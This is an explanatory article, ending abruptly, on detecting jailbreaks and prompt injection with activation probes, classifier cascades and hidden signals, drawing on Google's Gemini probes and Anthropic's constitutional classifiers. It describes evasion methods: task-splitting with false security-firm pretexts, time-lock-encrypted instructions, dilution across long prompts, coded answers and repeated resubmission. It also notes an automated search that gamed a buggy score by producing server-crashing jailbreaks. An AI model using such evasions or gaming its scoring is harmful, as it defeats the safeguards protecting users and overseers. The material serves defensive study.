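# Detecting adversarial AI requests with internal state the attacker cannot see

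## What an attacker can see, and what a detector can keep hidden

Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) use detectors to find requests the model should not help with. Some of these requests are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make it act against its own user. Most detectors search the text for forbidden terms or pass it to a second model that classifies it as safe or unsafe. But attackers write the text and can often run the same checks themselves. Developers have therefore also built detectors that use information the attacker cannot read, such as the numbers a model computes while it processes a request, a secret key, the history of earlier requests, or a log of an AI agent's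 actions.

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), shows why text alone can be too little to identify an attacker. A programmer who maintains the code sends it to fix the flaws, while an intruder who has copied the code from somebody else's server sends the same words to learn where to break in. A keyword filter passes the request. A public guard model (a safety classifier that anyone can download, like Meta's Llama Guard) also passes it, since programmers ask for this every day. So does a refusal check, which looks at whether the protected model declines, because the model helps.

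All three checks rely on visible signals, which are things an attacker can read, reproduce or test. A forged input is an adversarial request that matches every visible signal of a safe one. The term applies here even though the intruder had to fake almost nothing.

Attackers have worked this way in practice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the coding tool Claude Code to target roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the group is Chinese and state-sponsored. The operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. They also split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and left out the context that would have revealed its purpose.

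A detector could still distinguish the intruder's request from the maintainer's by using either a fact that is not in the text or something in the text that the three checks were too weak to extract. Most of what follows depends on the difference between these two possibilities.

### What a guard can decide from what it observes

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) states the first possibility precisely in a theorem. The paper is about AI agents that act on stale information, such as an agent that checks a passport application and still relies on that check after the applicant edits a field. But the theorem applies to any guard that has to decide on partial information.

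Take a set R of situations that might be the actual one. Write obs(s) for what the guard receives in situation s, and A(s) for the statement that going ahead in s is acceptable. The guard is a rule that turns each observation into "accept" or "reject". It is sound if it never accepts in an unacceptable situation. Alglave and Cousot prove that the most permissive sound guard is this one:

accept observation o if A(s) holds for every s in R with obs(s) = o; otherwise reject.

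A guard decides from the observation alone, so it must make the same decision in every situation that produces the same observation. If any of those situations is unacceptable, a sound guard rejects them all. If all are acceptable, rejecting them gains nothing. A perfect guard, one that accepts every acceptable situation and rejects every unacceptable one, therefore exists only when no acceptable situation produces the same observation as an unacceptable one.

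The maintainer and the intruder are two such situations. A sound guard that receives only the text must reject both. As Alglave and Cousot point out, rejecting the maintainer only withholds permission and does not mean that the maintainer did anything wrong. They also show that adding situations to R can remove acceptances but never add them. By this standard, a provider who thinks of a new way to misuse an ordinary request must then refuse that request.

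No provider could run a general-purpose chatbot like that, and in practice all of them tolerate some errors. But no threshold or amount of training data can separate two identical observations. A further observation helps if it differs between the two cases. OpenAI took this approach with its own example when it began to tie access to its more permissive cyber capabilities to the user's identity and trustworthiness. Under the later name Daybreak, OpenAI reviews each application, including the applicant's intended use of the model, before it grants access.

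### Activations and linear probes

The other approach is to look inside the model. An LLM splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector using information from other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" differ after "river" and after "savings". The vectors for every token at every layer are the model's activations. In the usual design, a token's vector depends only on the text up to and including that token, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole request.

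A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on such vectors. The standard version is linear:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

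Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let w = (2, 1, 1.5) and b = −2. A harmful request produces h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), so w·h = 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.9. Adding b gives 0.9, and the score is about 0.71. A harmless request produces h = (0.1, 0.4, 0.3), so w·h = 1.05. Adding b gives −0.95, and the score is about 0.28. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the harmful request and passes the harmless one, but with a threshold of 0.8 it passes both.

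To find w and b, the developer runs labelled requests through the model, stores the activations, and uses logistic regression to fit the weights so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. The model itself does not change. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) counts logistic regression on activations as one of two common ways to monitor an LLM, the other being to ask a second LLM in plain language. Such probes are attractive mostly because they need little extra compute, since they reuse activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized LLM monitors on conversations that might lead to serious harm, while using six orders of magnitude less compute.

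Probes need not be linear. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) took the last-token vector from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a six-layer network on it. The network has 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the model's own size. On AEGIS 2.0, a public set of labelled conversations, it reached an F1 score of 83.5%, against 81.9% for WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3, which are both hundreds of times larger. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct.) On a second set, WildJailbreak, the probe reached 99.1%, but Khatri and colleagues used only the plain harmful prompts in that set and left out the disguised ones. They tested recognition of harmful content and left resistance to attackers for future work.

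### Two kinds of hidden signal

A hidden signal is information that a detector uses and that the attacker cannot read or predict. Khatri and colleagues argue that external filters give a defender no informational advantage, because they work with the same inputs and outputs the attacker has, whereas activations are out of reach for anyone without the model's weights. An attacker without the weights indeed cannot read the activations, but the attacker still writes the input from which the model computes them, and so may still be able to steer them.

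There is a more basic restriction too. Activations depend on the input and the weights, and on nothing else. If the maintainer and the intruder send the same text in the same context, the model computes the same vectors for both, and any probe gives both the same score. (On a busy server the numbers can differ very slightly from one run to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the number of requests that the server handles at once, which changes the order of additions and hence the rounding. Nothing about the sender leaks in.)

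Prompts can also be recovered from activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations in standard LLMs. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at a single layer. It works from left to right, using the tokens recovered so far to test candidates for the next one until the computed vector matches the observed one.

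Together, these results and the theorem of Alglave and Cousot imply that the best sound guard on activations accepts exactly what the best sound guard on text accepts, because two situations have the same activations exactly when they have the same text. The data processing inequality is a general version of this result in information theory. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can make data easier to work with but cannot create information.

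Probes are still worth building because real detectors fall far short of the best possible guard. A phone book in random order contains the same facts as a sorted one, but it is useless to someone with only a minute to search it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures how much information an observer with limited computing power can get out of a signal. By this measure, computation can increase information. An LLM has already used billions of operations to work out what a request is about, and a probe reads the result with one multiplication per entry of the model's internal state. This can expose a request whose text is harmful but disguised, though not an intruder who sends the same words as the maintainer.

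Keys, histories and logs hold information that the input does not contain. In the espionage campaign, each task looked innocent on its own, but a history of all the tasks could reveal their purpose. Similarly, a detector can use a log of an agent's actions to check the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. A secret key contains no information about the sender, but it prevents an attacker from working out the detector's check in advance.

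### Filters weaker than the model they protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that there are models for which no text filter running much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The condition on speed is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost as much to run, and somebody would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

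The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that its maker can produce quickly but that takes everyone else a set amount of time to solve. Solving the classic version means computing r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who does not know the primes has to square r t times in a row, and cryptographers assume that extra computers do not speed this up. The maker knows the primes and can avoid this by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

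As a small example, let n = 5 × 7 = 35, r = 2 and t = 10. The long way squares r ten times modulo 35 and gives 16. The short way reduces the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 modulo 4 × 6 = 24 to get 16, then computes 2^16 modulo 35, which is also 16. The shortcut saves almost no work here, but when t is in the billions it saves nearly all of it.

In the construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted instruction looks like random bits, and the attacker uses those bits to replace a text generator's random choices as it writes an ordinary prompt. No fast filter can distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, recovers the instruction and follows it.

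Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model's behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that such models exist, assuming time-lock puzzles are secure, but not that Gemini or Claude is one. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a weaker assumption is enough and the result covers every filter with a feasible running time. A companion theorem about filters on the model's answers shows that, for some models and standards of harm, no efficient filter can pick out the harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model.

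Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, and that querying the model without seeing inside it is not enough. This is a limited argument for reading activations. In the case they construct, the decoded instruction appears somewhere in the model's computation. A probe could in principle find it there, but no fast text filter could. The theorem does not establish whether a trained probe would find it, which has to be tested empirically.

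### What the attacker knows about the detector

Any claim that a detector is robust depends on what the attacker is allowed to know, and evaluations differ widely on this. The weakest attacker assumed has no access to the detector. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study prompt injection by such an attacker, who controls the content that an agent's tools return but has no access to the model either and does not adapt the attack to the defence. They state these assumptions openly. Of the eleven evaluations of such detectors that they audited, only one included an adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and shapes the attack to pass it.

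Seeing the detector's verdicts makes an attacker considerably stronger, because they can search for a request that passes by submitting one, checking whether it was flagged and trying again, without understanding how the detector works. In *FlipJev* (2026), 11 of 28 automated searches that worked from a decision model's answers overturned a confident verdict, and the median successful search took 1,287 queries.

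An attacker with full access has the weights of both the model and the detector, and can use calculus to find the direction in which each change to the input moves the detector's score. The search can run on private hardware, where the provider can't see it. An attacker with intermediate access knows the detector's design but lacks its trained weights, and can build an imitation, called a surrogate, to test attacks against. Probes are exposed to this when the underlying model is open, since anyone can compute its activations and train a similar probe on them. If the model is closed, the attacker would have to train a surrogate on another model and hope it behaves similarly. *Activation Monitoring* reported in 2024 that simple probes withstood attack better than text classifiers at every level of access.

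A provider partly controls which of these attackers it faces, because it decides what happens after a detection. If it blocks a request openly, the attacker learns that the attempt failed. Suppose one in a thousand of an attacker's rewordings would get past the detector. With open blocking, the attacker needs about a thousand tries on average and can stop at the first one that isn't blocked. If the provider instead only records a flag the attacker can't see, every rewording gets an answer, so the attacker never learns which one went undetected, and the provider collects hundreds of flags.

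When a detector flags a request silently, the model still answers it. Abbasi and colleagues make the same point about their own setting, where an analyst reviews sessions after they end, so recall measures how many hijacked sessions are identified later, not how many actions are prevented. Silent flagging therefore suits harm that takes many requests, but it comes too late when a single answer could do the damage. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it identified them, and an attacker cannot tell from a ban which of thousands of requests led to it.

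### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The harmful inputs it misses are false negatives. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both rates and on how common harmful inputs are.

Take a million requests of which 100 are harmful, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Of roughly 10,000 flags, then, 90 are right, or fewer than one in a hundred. In general, with π for the share of harmful requests (the base rate), R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

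precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The same detector looks entirely different at other base rates:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80,000 | 72,000 | 9,200 | 88.7% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the 8% in the top row as its estimate of the share of queries in real deployments that are malicious in any way. Requests for serious help with an intrusion, for example, are presumably much rarer. The middle row matches a worked example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which adds that the precision a provider can accept depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A phone call to confirm a large transfer is tolerable even if most such calls are unnecessary. Blocking 9,999 innocent users to stop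 90 attackers is much harder to defend, which is another reason to prefer silent flags when the evidence is weak.

Published test results tend to obscure all this. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was only 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing the share of difficult cases among the harmless sessions moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. At an attack rate of 0.1%, by the formula, its precision would be about 0.004.

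One remedy is a much lower false-positive rate. At 0.01% instead of 1%, the detector in the million-request example would raise about 100 false flags beside its 90 correct ones. Another is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute checks every request and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more. If a second detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate examines only the roughly 10,000 flagged requests, it keeps 81 of the harmful ones and about 100 of the harmless ones, and precision rises from under 1% to about 45%. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. If both wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second stage removes few of them. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which makes them a sensible pair for a cascade.

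## Google's probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Google uses probes to look for people who want Gemini's help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into the public versions of Gemini. The study covers only what users send, not Gemini's answers.

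Like other probes, Google's were attractive mainly because they were cheap, costing less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as an LLM monitor.

The attacker doesn't have Gemini's weights or the probe's, and doesn't know the probe's threshold. But the attacker chooses the prompt's length, which alone was enough to defeat the simplest probe.

### Security questions that look like attacks

In the team's data, defenders' questions can closely resemble attackers'. One harmless prompt is a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. One attack prompt is a question about how to execute an SQL injection, which means inserting database commands through a website's input fields. Both are about how a real technique works. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled these prompts.

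Ordinary programming questions look less like attacks than harmless security questions do, but they are far more common, so false alarms on them matter more. Kramár and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately on ordinary traffic and on harmless security questions, which they call hard negatives.

### From thousands of token scores to one

The linear probe described earlier scored a single vector. A prompt has one vector for every token, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them, called pooling. Google's team took the vectors from a layer halfway through the model. Write x_j for the vector of token j, and n for the number of tokens. The simplest rule is mean pooling, which scores every token and takes the average:

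f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

Averaging the probe's token scores fails when a short harmful passage sits in a long prompt. Suppose that 20 consecutive tokens score +4 each, the other 9,980 score −1 each, and the probe flags prompts with an average above 0. The average is (20 × 4 − 9,980) / 10,000 = −0.99, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. A prompt with nothing harmful would average −1, so the harmful passage raises the average by only 0.01.

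An attention probe takes a weighted average instead. It first runs each vector through a small neural network to get a shorter vector y_j. It then applies two learned vectors, q and v. The product v·y_j is the token's score, and exp(q·y_j) is its weight:

f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

The outer sum runs over several "heads", each with its own q and v, so different heads can detect different things. Harmful tokens can outweigh the rest if their weights are large enough, but the weights they need grow with the length of the prompt. With one head, the 20 harmful tokens in the example must each weigh about 125 times as much as a harmless token to bring the average above 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they must each weigh more than 11,000 times as much. Training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such extreme weights.

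The team's MultiMax design drops the average. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful passage, but every extra token adds another chance of a false positive. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

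The design that the team selected for its further experiments, the maximum of rolling means, sits between these two. Kramár and colleagues credit the basic idea to McKenzie and colleagues and combine it with attention weights. For each window of w tokens ending at position t, a head computes

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, with both sums running from j = t − w + 1 to t,

where v_j = v·y_j is the token's score and α_j its attention weight. The final score is the largest v̄_t anywhere in the prompt. With w = 10, the team's default, at least one window in the example falls entirely inside the harmful passage, so the score is +4 however long the prompt is. A single stray token at +4 can't do the same, because its nine neighbours at −1 pull the window down.

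The team also tried a linear probe with an exponential moving average, a design from earlier work at Anthropic. It updates a running average at each token, giving half the weight to the new token's score and half to the previous average, and it reports the highest value reached. In the 10,000-token example, with equal attention weights and one head, the designs compare as follows:

| Pooling rule | 20 harmful tokens in a row | One stray token at +4 |
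|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Moving average, then maximum | +4.00 | +1.50 |
| Maximum over tokens | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | +4.00 | −0.50 |

Only the last rule flags the passage and ignores the stray token. It also needs little computation and can run as the tokens come in, because the probe keeps only the last ten scores and the highest average so far.

### Short prompts for training, long ones for testing

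The small training set had 3,175 prompts, of which 1,928 were short attacks, 1,206 were short ordinary prompts and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The team left out long prompts because the activations for a large set of them, some with up to a million tokens, don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips. When the team did train one attention probe on long prompts, training cost 22 times as much.

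The team deliberately made the test prompts differ from the training prompts, as real traffic would. The long harmless prompts are coding questions padded with entire code repositories, and they average more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the team put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The multi-turn attacks start innocently and escalate, and the team paired them with security conversations that never turn malicious. Another set applies publicly known jailbreaks to the short attacks. For the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a narrative that contains the request.

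To set each probe's threshold, the team minimised a weighted error on separate validation prompts:

weighted error = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on data set i. The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on an ordinary data set therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses on an attack set. The weight of 2 reflects a decision that occasionally flagging a security professional is acceptable.

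The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This helped less than choosing a better design. It typically cut the test error by 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run, while typical runs of the linear mean probe and the best design differed by 3.9 points.

### What the probes caught and missed

The table gives the rates of false alarms and misses, in per cent, for the main designs and for two LLMs that the team prompted to classify the same requests. The last column is the weighted error over all the test sets, including some that the table leaves out.

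| Detector | False alarms: short ordinary | False alarms: long ordinary | False alarms: short security questions | Missed: long attacks | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: narratives | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.09 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.71 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 10.64 | 33.87 | 2.21 |
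| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.17 | 7.04 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1 | 1.72 | 5.37 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 11.28 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.71 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.07 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 4.70 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.17 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
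| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 11.41 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 16.78 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 8.63 |

The linear mean probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks, the plain attention probe missed 87.88%, and the selected probe missed 3.03%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the linear probe would have caught two and the selected probe would have missed seven. The plain attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' table, although they write that attention probes overtrigger on such prompts. Its errors were missed attacks, as expected if long prompts dilute the attack's signal. The same design missed only 1.34% when trained on long prompts, so the problem was the lack of long prompts in its original training data.

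MultiMax, by contrast, found nearly every long attack but flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of them. The moving-average probe had low miss rates, especially on narratives, because it flagged many prompts of every kind, including 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The team set out to make probes work on long prompts, and its new designs largely succeeded. But the selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, about twice the share that prompted Flash missed. The 41 multi-turn examples in training may have been too few. A ten-token window is also a poor fit for an attack whose purpose emerges over several messages, although each token's activations carry some information about earlier tokens.

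Whether the probes beat the LLMs depends on the weights used to calculate error. The paper's text says a variant of the rolling-means probe outperformed every LLM, but the table shows the lowest error for prompted Flash, at 2.04%. In an earlier version of the work, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under those weights the selected probe did better, with an error of 0.88% compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. It also flagged only 0.21% of short ordinary prompts, but it missed 69.61% of the narratives, so the team changed the weights. The evidence supports calling the probes comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost, but not better. It also doesn't show which of the leading probes is best, since the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time when the team resampled its training runs.

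In the earlier example of a million requests containing 100 attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks, if all were short, and raise about 7,000 false alarms. This estimate is probably pessimistic for general traffic, because the ordinary prompts in the short test set were all about coding. Still, a provider could hardly block users based on the probe alone.

### An automated search for probe designs

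AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The team gave it a plain attention probe as a starting point, and it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. Early in the run, AlphaEvolve arrived at MultiMax on its own, with learned weights for combining the heads. The final design scales the feature values with learned gates, then records each feature's highest and lowest values across the prompt.

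Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half of the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one, but in the results table the weighted error falls only from 3.53% to 2.53%, a little over a quarter of the way to zero. They attribute part of the apparent progress during the search to noise, since some random starting weights happen to score well. AlphaEvolve's probe trained only on short prompts, but the team used some long prompts to score candidates during the search. The probe's low error on long prompts is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the selected probe's.

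The system also exploited mistakes in the scoring. When the team used it to improve prompts for testing the detectors, the scoring counted a missing response as a success, so the system produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers. The team fixed this by counting missing responses as failures.

### A cascade with two thresholds

A probe's score also shows how sure it is. The team used this to build a cascade with a prompted LLM as the second stage and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

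- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, accept the prompt;
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the LLM and use its answer;
- if the score is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt.

For instance, with τ₁ = −3 and τ₂ = 2, the cascade accepts a prompt that scores −5, flags one that scores 6, and sends one that scores 0.4 to the LLM.

To choose the thresholds, the team starts with a policy that sends every prompt to the LLM. It then moves prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, starting with those that add the least error per LLM call saved. Some of these steps lower the error because the probe is right about some prompts that the LLM gets wrong, so the best policy uses the LLM for only some prompts. With Flash as the LLM, Kramár and colleagues put that share at about 8% of inputs, though an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The cascade had a lower error than the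 probe or Flash alone, and it could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the cost saving than for the accuracy gain.

The policy with the lowest error needs no randomness, but a provider with a fixed budget could also mix two pairs of thresholds by assigning prompts to them at random. The team points out that attackers could then resubmit the same prompt until they got a favourable assignment.

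The cascade can't correct every mistake the probe makes, because it doesn't send a disguised attack to the LLM if the probe scores it below τ₁. Flash missed 20.65% of the narratives and the selected probe missed 42.46%, so Flash could correct some of the probe's misses that score above τ₁.

### Attackers who adapt

The narratives are the team's main test of deliberate evasion. A rewritten attack might lose its harmful content, and a detector would then be right to let it through. The team therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the monitor didn't flag it and a second model judged Gemini's answer at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

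The team first built a more elaborate attacker. An LLM had up to ten turns to work on each request, and after each turn it learned whether it had passed the monitor and whether Gemini had given harmful help. On 100 requests with 20 runs each, this feedback didn't help. The comparison was with an attacker who simply repeats the first turn. If M of N first attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

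1 − (1 − M/N)^T.

For example, if 4 of 20 first attempts at a request succeed, ten such attempts have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Across all requests, plain repetition did better than learning from feedback whenever there was more than one turn. The team therefore used a single rewrite per request in its main test. AlphaEvolve had improved the instructions for this rewrite, raising the success rate of one attempt from 20% to 26%.

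This makes it hard to treat the 42.46% as a limit on what an attacker could do. The model that wrote the narratives got one attempt at each request and never saw the selected probe's verdict, which is much less than a determined attacker would have. Feedback didn't help the one LLM attacker tested, but a better attacker might make more use of it. The success of plain repetition is another reason to flag requests silently.

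Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite other work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible. Every detector they tested, including LLMs, missed some of the publicly known jailbreaks, and all but one of the probe variants missed more than 1% of them. They present probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures aimed at users rather than single prompts.

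### Results since January 2026

More training data may help with some of this. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work sessions. Their probe carries a small memory from token to token instead of using a fixed window. They set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the LLM Kimi K3. Accuracy was still rising as they added data.

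The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labels from the same LLM process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy and one call per passage. The probe's main advantage was locating the harm within a session. At deciding whether a session contained any harm, it was about as good as other leading probe designs, including one with attention pooling like Google's. On isolated requests, which are closer to what Google's team tested, all three LLM monitors did better than the new probe at low false-alarm rates.

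Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against Beam. The share of all attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had worked against Beam without the probe and never saw its classifications, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

The January paper still appears to be the only detailed public account of Google's own probes. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google released a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Zorz (2026) wrote in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these users get the model without its cyber guardrails. Google's *Gemini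 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both this trusted access and the safeguards that run while the model is in use. Like OpenAI's vetting, the program prevents approved defenders' questions from causing false alarms.

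## Anthropic's classifiers that read Claude's activations

Unlike Google's probes, which read only what the user sends, Anthropic's probes also read what Claude writes back, one token at a time, so they can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic developed them to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has since used the same design against cyberattacks. An attacker doesn't have the weights of Claude or the probes, but does learn when the system blocks an answer.

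The design grew out of an earlier one that read only text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. The rules allow Claude to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to scale up the production of restricted chemicals. An LLM without safety training wrote example conversations for each rule, and the team used them to train two smaller LLMs as classifiers. One checked the user's prompt and the other checked Claude's answer as it appeared.

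With these classifiers, Claude refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. They increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The team also paid outsiders to attack (red-team) a stricter early version. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exploited a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

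### Why judging prompt and answer separately failed

Further red-teaming exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text so that the input classifier did not flag it. They could also get Claude to answer in terms that only made sense to someone who had read the prompt, so the answer looked harmless to the output classifier.

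The problem of identical observations also arises here, because an answer that discusses a dangerous chemical under a harmless name can match an answer about something harmless. In that case, the only difference is in the prompt.

Such attacks make Claude less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks of this general kind, it scored 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between those two scores because it suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce Claude's capability less.

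To fix this, the team used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The existing input classifier did this well, so the team needed no new training method. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read Claude's answers too. The team then added a model a third of the size, which checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, this cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

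The small model, which still had to process every token of every conversation, used about 77% of the remaining compute. A probe can do the same job with almost no extra compute.

### One score per token, from every layer

Google's probes use the activations of one layer halfway through Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues join the vectors from all of Claude's layers into one long list, ψ_t, for each token t. The token's score is then linear, as in the simplest probes:

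z_t = w·ψ_t + b

The team uses Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much compute the probe needs. The probe reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers, so it has 188,416 weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 377,000 operations per token. A small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

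A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, and probes on fewer layers let through more.

During training the team averages the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one stray high score does little damage, as with Google's ten-token windows:

z̄_t = (1/16)(z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})

The team got the best results with windows of around 16 tokens. Shorter windows let more noise through, and much longer ones presumably dilute short harmful passages, as mean pooling did in Google's tests.

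In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average so that it has to store only one number between tokens. Google's moving-average probe raised many false alarms, but this is weak evidence about Anthropic's version, because Google's probe smoothed over only a few tokens and was trained differently.

### Harmless openings in harmful conversations

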